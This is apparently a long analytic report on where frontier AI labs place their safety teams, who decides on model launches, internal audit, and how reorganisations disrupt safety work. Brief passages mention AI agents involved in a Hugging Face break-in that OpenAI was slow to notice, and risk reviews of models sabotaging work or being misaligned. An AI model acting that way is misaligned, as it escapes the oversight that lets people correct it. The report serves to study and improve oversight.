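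#### Departures and the DeepMind Institute

Two members of the AGI safety team, not the responsibility team, announced in mid-September that they had left. Both gave reasons other than the reorganisation, although the timing made the reorganisation look like the cause. Josh Engels had left about three weeks before his announcement of September 12, so he was gone a few days before news of the reorganisation came out. Raj's *Google DeepMind researcher quits, says AI may cause 'immense harm'* reports that Engels had enjoyed the work and left for METR because of "how high the stakes are right now". He thought that current models were not aligned well enough to begin building their own successors. Bilal Chughtai also gave the general danger of AI as his reason, and called on companies to slow down and coordinate, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026).

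On September 16, about two weeks after the move, Google opened the DeepMind Institute. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg is its managing editor and leads it with Manyika and Hassabis, according to *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026). Its first essays included one on economic policy and one by Shah and Dragan on keeping models' reasoning readable.

The DeepMind Institute and the responsibility team are both concerned with AI's effects on society, but the institute is not a replacement for the team. It describes itself as a platform for publishing and discussing ideas, and its essays do not represent Google's official view. Nothing in its description suggests that it tests models or takes part in launch decisions.

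#### Whether the assurances have held

Three months after the move, there is no public evidence of whether Google has kept King's assurances. Nobody outside Google has figures for the team's headcount or compute since September. Staff who feared losing access to information about Gemini's development have not said publicly whether they did.

Google's risk reports could help show whether its safety team has lost access. For Gemini 3, Google published its reasons for judging the model safe to release, gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and used outside evaluators, including Apollo Research. A reader could compare the chemical, biological and nuclear tests in that report with those for Gemini 4, including which versions of the model the testers received and how long they had. Less thorough testing would suggest that the team had lost access. Equally thorough testing would be weaker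 evidence that it had kept access, because a team can reuse old tests for a while after it stops hearing about new developments.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft eliminated its Ethics and Society team in two stages. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer in March 2023 that the team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022 Microsoft cut it to about seven in a reorganisation and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. It eliminated the remaining jobs in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs.

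John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice president for AI, told the team in 2022 that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said the pressures would remain the same. He also said that Microsoft wanted its product teams to take on more of the responsibility and that the team was not going away, but five months later it no longer existed.

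Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules and oversees sensitive uses. Former members of Ethics and Society told Platformer that their job had been to show product designers how to apply those rules, and to write new ones where none existed. Without them, designers had fewer people to explain what the rules meant for a particular product.

In one of its last projects, the team warned in writing that Microsoft's image generator, Bing Image Creator, could imitate living artists and damage their livelihoods. Researchers proposed remedies such as blocking artists' names. Platformer found that Microsoft had not adopted these before testing the product in several countries, while Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the concerns. As with the security warnings at OpenAI, the difficulty was getting the company to act.

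Microsoft's wider responsible-AI workforce grew in the same year. In its first responsible-AI transparency report, from May 2024, the company counted more than 400 people working on responsible AI, up from 350 a few months before. More than half of them worked on it full time. Microsoft was removing a central group of specialists while adding staff elsewhere. But a larger headcount that includes part-time contributors does not make up for losing what a small team knew, and the figures are Microsoft's own.

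Microsoft has not said what priority it now gives the agent-safety research that moved into Microsoft AI with the AI Frontiers lab in September 2026.

### Meta's Responsible AI team

Meta ended two such teams in just over a year. In September 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had disbanded Responsible Innovation, a group of about two dozen engineers, ethicists and others who looked for possible harms in new products. The company said it would spread the work among its product teams.

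In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta was also breaking up its Responsible AI team, formed in 2019. Most members went to the generative AI product group, and some to AI infrastructure. A spokesperson said the members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. The breakup did less damage than the team's name suggests. Business Insider had already described the team as badly weakened by layoffs earlier that year, with little autonomy because its proposals had to go through long negotiations with other departments.

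The new arrangement put people who study a model's faults next to those who build products with it. It also gave the safety staff managers whose main task was to ship those products, while Meta was racing to catch up with OpenAI. No public record shows how much time they still spent on safety.

The generative AI group did not last either, so the people who joined it in 2023 were probably reorganised again when Meta created its Superintelligence Lab in 2025. By February 2026 that lab had a director of alignment, Summer Yue. A month later Meta gave some evaluation work to Maher Saba's applied engineering organisation. Such evaluations mostly measure how well a model performs, and Meta has not made clear whether Saba's staff also test for dangerous capabilities.

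NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the reviews in which staff assess the risks that new app features pose to privacy and to users. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still judge new and complex ones. Later that year it laid off some of the employees who did such reviews. Automation can reduce a safety workforce without dissolving any team, so the reduction would not appear in a list of reorganisations.

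### Anthropic's alignment, safeguards and policy teams

Anthropic gained from the break-up of OpenAI's Superalignment team. Jan Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, within two weeks of resigning from OpenAI, to lead a new team working on much the same problem. TechCrunch reported that Leike would answer to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and that Anthropic's existing researchers on scalable oversight would move under Leike. Scalable oversight means ways for people to supervise AI whose work they cannot fully check. This reorganisation enlarged a safety team, and it shows that research ended at one lab may continue at a rival.

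At Anthropic, a separate Safeguards group deals with misuse. Anthropic said in August 2025 that the group's specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering write usage rules, build classifiers and investigate suspicious accounts. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 and has since warned that AI is developing faster than people can control it, according to Blueprint for Free Speech. The resignation is not evidence that the team moved or closed.

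The company's third group, the Frontier Red Team, tests models for abilities such as hacking and helping to make biological weapons. In September 2025 Fortune reported that it had about 15 members and belonged to the policy organisation under Jack Clark. A similar arrangement alarmed Google's staff a year later. It may matter a lot, however, that Clark co-founded Anthropic, which employs a few thousand people and mostly builds models, while Google's global affairs division serves a company with dozens of other businesses to defend.

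Anthropic changed this arrangement in March 2026. It created the Anthropic Institute, led by Clark, and put the Frontier Red Team in it, along with the researchers who study AI's effects on society and the economy. Public policy became its own team under Sarah Heck. This partly separated Anthropic's testers from its lobbyists, though Clark remained a prominent public voice for the company. Six months later, Google brought its own testers and lobbyists closer together.

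These changes created or combined teams, and Anthropic was growing fast throughout, which made it easier to start new groups without closing old ones. Anthropic has probably not dissolved a major safety team, because former members would have had good reason to mention it and reporters would have wanted to cover it. But the company may still move its safety staff as often as its rivals do, since a new manager for a team of 15 would seldom make the news.

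## Does safety work do better inside the research organisation or apart from it?

Research on making models behave well is better done close to the people who train them, but deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is better done at some distance from those people. The arguments on both sides rest mostly on incentives and a handful of incidents.

### The case for integration

OpenAI put its safety teams under its vice president of research in July 2026. Mark Chen wanted the teams to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". TNW contrasts this earlier role with treating safety as a final checkpoint before launch.

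By the last week before a launch, the lab has made most of the decisions that determine how dangerous the model is. It has chosen the training data, designed the rewards and paid for the training. A tester who finds a problem then can ask for a filter or a delay, but training a different model would be expensive. A safety researcher who helped design the rewards might have prevented the problem months earlier.

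The people who trained a model are best placed to repair it, because they know what they changed and when. DeepMind's alignment researchers would have found it much harder to install their probes in Gemini if they had worked in another division.

Developers can also easily resent and ignore a safety review that comes late. If they meet the testers only when a launch date is at risk, they will tend to see them as an obstacle. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team could warn about the company's image generator but did not control the product.

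Anthropic offers some evidence that safety improves when it becomes part of the builders' job. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the company's rules, which made certain safeguards a condition of launching a model, as "an internal forcing function". Anthropic reports that this pushed it to develop more accurate classifiers for blocking dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. The company was judging its own policy, but it also admitted that other parts of the policy had not worked.

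### The case for independence

A head of research is responsible for how good the models are and how soon they are ready. If the same person also sets the testers' pay, promotions and compute, the testers know they could lose some of these over an unwelcome result. This can matter even if nobody suppresses anything. A manager may ask for another test run, a narrower reading of the result or a calmer summary, and each request may be reasonable. According to TNW, critics of OpenAI's change made a similar argument, that safety staff inside research have less leverage to delay or block a product.

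Danger thresholds make the conflict worse because a company faces new burdens when its model crosses one. Under Anthropic's earlier rules, a model that reached a higher capability level triggered costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that this gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached that level. Anthropic cited the same incentive to justify rewriting the rules.

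In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It concluded that the model could not, but conceded that this was becoming difficult to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced that threshold with a higher one, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Both decisions may have been right, and Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. But Anthropic judged the evidence and then changed the rule itself, although a positive finding would have placed burdens on the company.

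METR, a reviewer with less at stake, later drew on extensive non-public data from Anthropic for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of July 15 was low but, unlike Anthropic, thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. Two weeks after the review, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of Financial Times reporting, said that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The timing alone does not show that the review prompted this.

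Separating safety from research can also make it clear who decides whether to stop a launch. When everyone in research shares responsibility for safety, that decision falls to the most senior person present, who has often promised the launch date. If a named risk officer has to sign off on a launch, colleagues know whom to warn, and the board knows whom to question afterwards.

### What each side has to assume

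The case for integration assumes that a head of research will sometimes accept a weaker model or a later launch for the sake of safety. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that this can happen under integration. One cancellation is weak evidence, though, and the decision may have come from above the research organisation.

The case for independence depends on a separate office having enough information, compute and skilled staff to form its own view. If it receives only the finished model, it can't find what the developers left out of the tests. It also needs people good enough to argue with the developers, and many such people prefer to work near the models.

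Finally, a safety office needs power as well as distance from launch pressure, because without power even excellent advice can be ignored.

Much of the disagreement is about whether labs more often miss dangers or find them and carry on. Safety staff should be placed where they can see more if labs mostly miss dangers, but where they can better resist a decision to carry on if labs mostly find them. The Hugging Face break-in had elements of both failures, since OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing and some of its staff were already worried about security.

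### Different tasks need different distances

"Safety" covers several jobs, and the best place for one can be a poor place for another.

| Task | Why it needs closeness | Why it needs distance |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Researchers need to change how a model is trained | They may drift towards the next release and neglect future dangers |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Testers need early versions and help in drawing out a model's full ability | Developers may explain away a bad result |
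| Misuse safeguards | Engineers have to build them into each product | Product managers may loosen them to please users |
| Judging whether a model is safe enough | The judge needs accurate technical advice | The judge should lose nothing by saying no |

The case for keeping safety work inside the research organisation is strongest for alignment research, because new training methods only make models safer if they are used in training, while the case for keeping it separate is strongest for judging whether a model should be released.

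Testing is harder to place because it involves two jobs. Someone has to get the best performance out of the model, which takes skill and access, and then decide what the score means for the launch. A lab can leave the testers in research and give the second job to another office, as long as that office sees the original results as well as the developers' interpretation.

### The three lines model

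Banks and other large companies often separate these jobs using the three lines model. The people who build or sell something are responsible for controlling its risks. A risk office sets limits, advises the builders and challenges their decisions. Internal auditors then check whether the builders and the risk office are doing what the company claims.

Who safety staff report to matters as much as what they do. Alignment researchers and safeguards engineers could report to the head of research, as the people who train the models do. A chief risk officer with a small testing staff would report to the chief executive and could also go to the board. The auditors would report to the board, so that no executive could quietly drop an audit of their own department.

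Frontier labs have parts of this arrangement, but the boundaries are often unclear. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them. An officer who approves a launch and also checks whether the company followed its launch rules is partly checking their own work.

### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

#### Anthropic

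Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest, took effect on July 8. Its approach dates from version 3.0 in February, which introduced Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, explaining the overall danger from its models and why it decided to continue. The reports cover all its public models, and internal ones that could pose significantly more risk.

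According to Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*, a weak source, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to the report under version 3.0 of the policy, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust then receive it. Williams and Freund add that the officer oversees compliance with the policy, and that an outside party checks once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. Staff with ordinary security clearance can read the unredacted reports.

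Anthropic (2026) says the Trust's members are independent of the company's managers and investors and hold no shares in it. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the members can also appoint a majority of the board.

The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its model adds little to existing risk, for example from rivals' models. The extra check is sensible here because a company under pressure can almost always point to a rival. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of the reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. The Trust can appoint new directors too, but that would be a slow way to stop a launch due in a week.

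Anthropic can also rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it issued five versions between late February and early July 2026. Version 3.0 dropped the company's implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low, and version 3.1 clarified that it remained free to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the most important provisions include chances for senior executives, the board and the Trust to veto major advances in capability, but concludes that outsiders mainly have to trust Anthropic because it can change the policy at any time.

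#### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on the safeguards it needs. The Safety Advisory Group uses both reports to judge how much risk would remain, but its advice does not bind OpenAI's leaders.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand information and review the leaders' decisions. This gives OpenAI a way to bypass its research managers, but how independent that process is depends on who sits on the advisory group. If the group were made up mainly of research managers, pressure to launch would again influence its advice.

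Google DeepMind's framework is much vaguer about who oversees a launch.

| Company | Who assesses | Who decides | Who can overrule or withhold approval | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own staff, with outside review in some cases | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, when the case rests on added risk | Board, Trust, staff and, with redactions, the public |
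| OpenAI, 2025 rules | Testing staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders | Board | Board committee; staff can ask for summaries |
| Google DeepMind | Alignment team and partner teams across Google | Launch Review forum | Not named in the framework | Governments in some severe cases, as an aim |

### A test result one week before launch

Suppose a lab plans to launch a model in a week, and a test suggests that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The lab's framework would require stronger safeguards for a model with that ability, but the test result is borderline.

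Borderline results are common in this field. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge it could run, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. The company then supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. In this example, more testing before Friday is unlikely to settle the question.

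#### If safety sits in research

The tester tells the head of safety, who tells the head of research that afternoon. Developers immediately check whether the test answers were in the training data, and over the weekend they build a stricter filter. By Monday, this lab understands the result better than it would under either of the other arrangements.

But the head of research has promised the model for Friday and now has to choose between two readings of an unclear result. If the filter seems to work, the chief executive may hear that the team found a problem and fixed it. That could be true, but the summary may leave out the tester's remaining doubts.

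#### If safety sits in a separate risk office

The tester tells the chief risk officer, who has not promised a launch on Friday. The chief risk officer goes to the chief executive the same day and alerts the board's safety committee.

The risk officer still needs help from the developers, who are busy finishing the model. The developers reply that the testers gave the model more help than a real novice could, and the risk office may not have anyone who can judge whether that is true. By Wednesday the chief executive has two contradictory memos.

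If the risk officer can only advise, the chief executive can side with the developers and launch the model. If the launch requires the officer's signature, the officer can delay it, even if the developers turn out to be right. Independence therefore causes some unnecessary delays, and a company that won't accept any should not expect much protection from its risk office.

#### If safety sits in public policy

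Safety testers who report to the head of policy are independent of the launch team but not of the company's political interests. The head of policy isn't responsible for the launch date, and knows which regulators to inform and how much damage a scandal would do. But the same executive may be lobbying those regulators for lighter rules, and a written finding that the company's model crossed a danger threshold would be awkward.

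Testers outside the lab also have to get their findings back into it. At Google, where testers moved to global affairs in September 2026, the launch forum is in DeepMind. If the forum disputes a finding, the lowest-ranking executive above both sides may be the company's chief executive, who has many other businesses to run. Meanwhile, the developers may have produced a newer version of the model without telling the testers, who could spend the week examining an outdated one.

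#### A second route to the top

In all three cases, a rule could protect the finding by requiring the tester's original report to go straight to someone outside the management chain. Without such a rule, a worrying result from OpenAI's safety teams would pass through Saachi Jain, Mia Glaese and Chen before it reached Sam Altman. If each of them had a 90% chance of passing it on without weakening it (a figure invented for illustration), the chance of it reaching Altman intact would be 0.9³, or about 73%.

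Removing one manager from the chain would raise this to 81%. Keeping all three and adding a separate route that works only half the time would raise it to about 86%, because the result would be lost only if both routes failed (1 − 0.27 × 0.5). An unreliable second route can therefore help more than a shorter chain. This assumes that the two routes fail for unrelated reasons. If everyone on both routes fears missing the same launch date, the gain will be smaller.

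### How the frameworks score on governance

In the December 2025 rating by Stelling and colleagues, risk governance counted for a quarter of each company's total score. One researcher scored all twelve companies on risk governance, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers chose the weights themselves, and they acknowledge that others might score some passages differently.

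Anthropic scored highest for governance at 49%, followed by the Emirati company G42 at 38% and OpenAI at 35%. The study was done at SaferAI, which had helped G42 write its framework. Microsoft scored 25%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%, and the median was 20%.

Anthropic and OpenAI did well on different things.

| Element | Anthropic | OpenAI | Highest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 75% |
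| Advisory committee | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ability to challenge management | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Board risk committee | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| Oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% | 75% |

Anthropic relied on a named officer and an outside trust, while OpenAI relied on committees. A company could use both approaches, and one that copied the best practice on every governance criterion would score 75%. Most of what a stronger structure needs is therefore already in use at some company. The main exception is internal audit, where even Microsoft, the highest scorer, did not make clear whether its auditors would examine AI risks or only compliance with procedures.

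These scores cover only written promises. Google DeepMind scores low partly because its framework is vague, although the lab has a launch forum and a safety council. xAI, by contrast, committed in its framework to sharing test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Anthropic's score is out of date because it refers to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

### What internal auditors could check

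*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a lab could fill that gap. Internal auditors work for a company but report to its board, and they are meant to have unrestricted access to its information. They would tell the board whether it could rely on the people and controls behind a decision on whether to launch a model, but they would not make that decision themselves. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice already have to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance.

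Gomez and colleagues describe three levels of audit:

- Model audits check whether safety tests and filters work as claimed. They give the most direct evidence about danger, but they are expensive, can hold up a launch and go out of date quickly as people find new jailbreaks.
- System audits check the controls around a model, such as access rights, logging and incident response. They last longer, and ordinary security auditors can do much of the work.
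- Governance audits check who makes decisions, what information they have and whether they can be overruled. They are the cheapest, because auditors can work mainly from interviews and documents.

In the launch example, a model audit could check whether the biological test was sound, and a governance audit could show why the tester's doubts never reached the chief executive. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, so an audit begun that Friday would finish too late for the launch. Auditors are more useful for finding a weak process before it matters, or for preventing a repeat.

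Frontier labs can change their decision-making structures too often for annual governance audits to stay accurate. OpenAI reportedly changed the managers above its safety teams twice between March and July 2026, so an audit from February would have described a chain of command that no longer existed. Gomez and colleagues think annual audits, which are usually used for high-risk areas, suit governance because decision-making structures change infrequently, but they also recommend extra reviews after a shock or rapid organisational change. A lab could treat any change to a safety team's reporting line as a trigger for such a review.

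#### Inside and outside auditors

A lab also has to choose who audits it. Its own employees know the systems and can handle secret material safely, but outsiders may not trust their verdict. Employees also need a waiting period before auditing anything they helped to build. An outside firm looks more independent but knows less about the lab, and may hesitate to offend a client that also buys its other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists.

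Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how much reviewers' access can differ from their independence. METR reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms for future reviews.

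Anthropic also had its own model, Claude Mythos 5, examine the misalignment section, and gave it access to many internal Slack channels, confidential documents and source code. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, the model took 24 minutes to produce a review that called the section honest and broadly accurate but found one passage more reassuring than the facts supported. METR was more independent than the model but had much less access.

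### Rules on paper and in practice

A company can have sound rules and still fail to follow them. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had documented its risks and written policies for handling incidents, so an auditor who read only the policies would have found little wrong. But it had not patched known vulnerabilities, and attackers used them.

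Something similar happened at Anthropic, the company with the highest governance score. In May 2025 it introduced filters to block dangerous exchanges about biological weapons. Clubic reports that on the platforms where outside contractors rated the models' answers, a setting meant for internal use turned off both the filters and the record of their alerts, so nobody noticed. The gap lasted 11 months and covered about 133 million exchanges by a pool of roughly 50,000 contractors. Many of the firms that hired them had screening too weak to stop even an unsophisticated malicious applicant.

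After discovering the gap, Anthropic had another model search the exchanges for dangerous biological content. The model flagged 1,197 exchanges, all but 62 of which came from company staff or from attempts to test the models. People read those 62 and found no clear misuse, though a handful could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses.

Moving the safety team to another department would probably not have exposed this fault. Either the researchers who built the filters or an independent auditor could have found it by testing the filters on the contractors' platforms. Anthropic itself disclosed the failure and raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible". It also concluded that other undiscovered problems of the same kind were now more likely.

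## How does the act of reorganising disturb safety work?

A safety team can lose months of useful work when it is moved, even to a better place in the organisation. Its members have to find out who now makes decisions, explain their projects to a new manager and win the help of people who don't know them. The direct evidence for this is limited, and comes mainly from one short passage in a study of people who worked on AI ethics. Other interviews with similar staff help to explain why moves would be so disruptive.

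### An intern with three bosses

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They also spent about 40 hours in 2022 at talks, conferences and webinars, where they could observe the profession in public but not daily work inside companies. They identified three main obstacles: pressure to launch products, targets that leave out ethics, and frequent reorganisations.

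Several interviewees brought up reorgs, and some said that product teams found them stressful too. The most detailed account comes from a doctoral student, whom the researchers call James, who had three bosses during a three-month internship at a large technology company. He could not find out what the company had learned from its earlier work, knowledge that would have helped him do his job better and avoid repeating past projects.

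An intern is an extreme case because he arrives with no contacts and has little time to make any. A permanent employee would have known whom to ask. But a fast-growing lab has many newcomers, who depend on a manager or a longer-serving colleague to tell them what the team has already tried.

James thought the habit of reorganising came from software engineering. Technology companies constantly run A/B tests, in which they show different users different versions of a feature and keep whichever performs better. He said managers treated staff and corporate structure the same way, and made a change whenever it might improve their metrics a little. Ali and colleagues connect this with Agile, a style of software development in which teams divide work into small tasks, release often and change direction quickly.

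A reorganisation is harder to undo than an A/B test. A company can restore the old version of a web page overnight, but if it breaks up a team and later puts it back together, the team doesn't immediately recover its contacts or the members who left.

Ali and colleagues add that reorgs could break up the working relationships that ethics staff had spent time building. They present this as a likely consequence, not as something an interviewee described, so the strength of the inference depends on how much these staff relied on such relationships.

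### Why personal ties matter so much

For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies. These workers relied heavily on working relationships, because most had no power to make a product team do anything. One belonged to a team that had its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so it had to go round the company looking for products to work on.

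Product teams didn't have to share their plans, so ethics staff learned about new products by getting to know the people who made them. An applied researcher on a new team relied on "folk knowledge" to decide which systems to audit and which to skip for lack of data or time. When a product team cooperated, it was often because someone there cared about fairness and had time to help.

The people Ali and colleagues interviewed gave similar accounts. Before presenting his results to a product team, Dave, a trust and safety specialist, would find out who had the most influence and who needed to be at the meeting. Ayesha, another interviewee, had to ask engineers for help without asking so often that they lost patience. The researchers separately contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of an ethics team at their own company. The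 sample is tiny, but it suggests that ethics staff who move to a new division may first have to tell their new colleagues that the company has an ethics team.

Some of the work had no official place in the company. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen worked on their projects alone, and 11 did the work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Their ability to settle an ethical dispute often depended on a network of colleagues who trusted them. Organisation charts don't show this volunteer work or these networks, so an executive planning a reorganisation could disrupt them without knowing it.

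A company can transfer a team's budget and job titles to another division in a day, but it can't guarantee that engineers will still be willing to answer the team's questions. The team can also lose their help if the company moves the engineers instead.

### How far the interviews apply to frontier labs

Most of these interviewees worked on issues like fairness and transparency, often at social media or business software companies. Testers at a frontier lab have a stronger official position because the lab's safety framework requires certain tests, so developers have to deal with them even if they dislike them. But these testers also depend more on early access and inside information, which a cooperative developer can supply long before the rules require it.

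The interviews are also old. Ahlawat and colleagues finished theirs in July 2023, before almost all of the labs' recent reorganisations, and ethics work has since become more formal. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. The earlier studies tend to describe individuals improvising on their own initiative, while those from 2023 onwards more often describe dedicated jobs, standard tests and regular documentation. These should make a team easier to move, because newcomers can read what their predecessors did and product teams must work with whoever holds the job. But the review found that ethics staff still had too little time, money and support.

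Refusals may have skewed the samples. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. People with the worst experiences may have been the most eager to talk, or the most afraid to. Interviews also show only what people experienced and believed, not what would have happened without a reorganisation. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used controlled experiments.

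Newer interviews come closer to frontier safety work but do not fill the gap. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with those who did. It mentions that reorganisations disrupt a company's memory and its staff's relationships, but it takes this point from Ali and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation.

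Nobody seems to have published an interview study asking safety staff at frontier labs what happened to their work after a move. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) does show that people at these companies will talk to outsiders who protect their anonymity. Its interviewees, who included seven current and four former research scientists from frontier companies, spoke in August and September 2025 about whether AI will automate AI research and what the risks would be, not about reorganisations.

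### What can go wrong

#### Knowledge disappears

A team's reports usually record the tests that worked, but its members also remember which tests failed, which results looked good only because of a mistake, and which developer can explain an unexpected number. If the company splits up the team, people may still know these things but no longer sit near anyone who needs the information.

Several people told Ahlawat and colleagues that they struggled to collect basic information about their companies' models. Sometimes the documentation was incomplete, or nobody understood a whole model because its original developers had left. A safety team in that position has to repeat old work before it can start anything new, and may not realise it is doing so.

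#### Contacts stop sharing information

A safety team that loses its contacts on product teams also loses early warning of launches. One manager in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues tried to keep track of product teams' launch plans but found that the teams sometimes kept the dates secret. A friend on the product team might mention a date months ahead. Without that friend, the testers may not hear of a launch until there is only time for a quick check.

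Reorganising can also reduce safety staff's access to the systems they test. An applied scientist in the same study said that product teams had not given ethics staff access to the system as customers would use it, so the staff had to write their own programs to collect its answers. This workaround, used on an ordinary consumer product, would be a poor way to test an unreleased model, because people outside the project can't collect its answers at all.

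#### A new manager changes the priorities

A new manager inherits projects that somebody else chose. Product teams usually plan two weeks to three months ahead, according to Ahlawat and colleagues, while ethics teams often need much longer. A manager used to product deadlines may look at a two-year project after three months and see nothing finished.

A company can also change a team's direction deliberately. One interviewee had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until the company redirected the team towards legal compliance. The interviewee thought the team was now doing the right thing for the company but not for its users. An outsider counting the team's members would have noticed no loss.

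Teams also depended on particular executives for money and staff, and for support when a safety fix conflicted with a product manager's plans. An executive who loses responsibility for a team may still sympathise with it, but will have less say in such arguments.

#### Two divisions contest the compute

The interviewees complained about shortages of staff, data and time rather than compute, so the evidence that reorganising can disrupt a team's access to compute comes from how labs allocate it. A team's compute normally comes out of its division's share. When the team moves, its old division has little reason to give up that compute, and its new division has its own projects to run. Even a temporary dispute could delay a test until after a launch, which may be why Google gave its responsibility team assurances about compute.

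#### Promises lose their owners

Safety staff often agree to let a product launch with some problems unsolved, on the understanding that its developers will fix them later. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics and product teams spread such fixes over several releases. If the only people who remember the agreement move to other jobs, perhaps nobody will ask for the next fix.

Interviewees told Rakova and colleagues that ethics work was easily neglected when it was unclear who should do it. One kept running into the question "Whose job is this?" A reorganisation can create the same uncertainty about work that previously had an owner. At one company in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues, managers laid off a senior ethics employee and informally asked a volunteer to carry on some of the work. The volunteer had another job and presumably none of the senior employee's authority.

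Large public promises can go the same way, as OpenAI's pledge of compute to its Superalignment team did.

#### People leave

Departures make all the earlier losses worse, because people who leave take their knowledge and contacts with them. In August 2024, Fortune reported Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left over several months. Many of them had other reasons to go, including disagreements with the company's leaders, so the figure does not measure the effect of a reorganisation.

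The interview studies don't show that a move drove anyone out either. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed in late 2019 had left their organisations by October 2020, but the researchers don't say why. Dave had started the ethics work at his company, and he left because he feared he would have to raise the alarm about a dangerous product without any protection. It is still plausible that moves lead some people to leave, since a person who has to win over new colleagues anyway gives up less by doing it at another company.

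### How often would the ties be intact?

Suppose a safety team needs four months after each move to rebuild its working relationships. The figure is invented, because none of these studies measured how long rebuilding takes. If the company moves the team once a year, those relationships are intact for eight months of every 12, or two thirds of the time. Moving the team every six months reduces that to two months of every six, or one third of the time.

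More generally, if rebuilding takes r months and the company moves the team every T months, the share of time with intact ties is:

1 − r/T

This holds as long as T is at least r. If the moves come any faster, the team never finishes rebuilding.

| Months needed to rebuild | A move every two years | A move every year | A move every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 83% | 67% |
| 4 | 83% | 67% | 33% |
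| 6 | 75% | 50% | 0% |

Moving the developers also disrupts their working relationships with the safety team. Suppose the company moves the safety team every January and the developers every July. Their ties would be intact only a third of the time, the same as if the safety team moved twice a year. If the company moved both groups in January, the share would return to two thirds.

The gaps matter most around launches. If a lab releases a model every two months and the safety team needs four months to rebuild its ties after each move, two of the year's six launches would happen before the ties were rebuilt with yearly moves, and four with half-yearly moves. The real pattern could be worse because labs often reorganise when they have fallen behind a rival, so the safety team may be looking for its new contacts while everyone else is rushing to finish a model.

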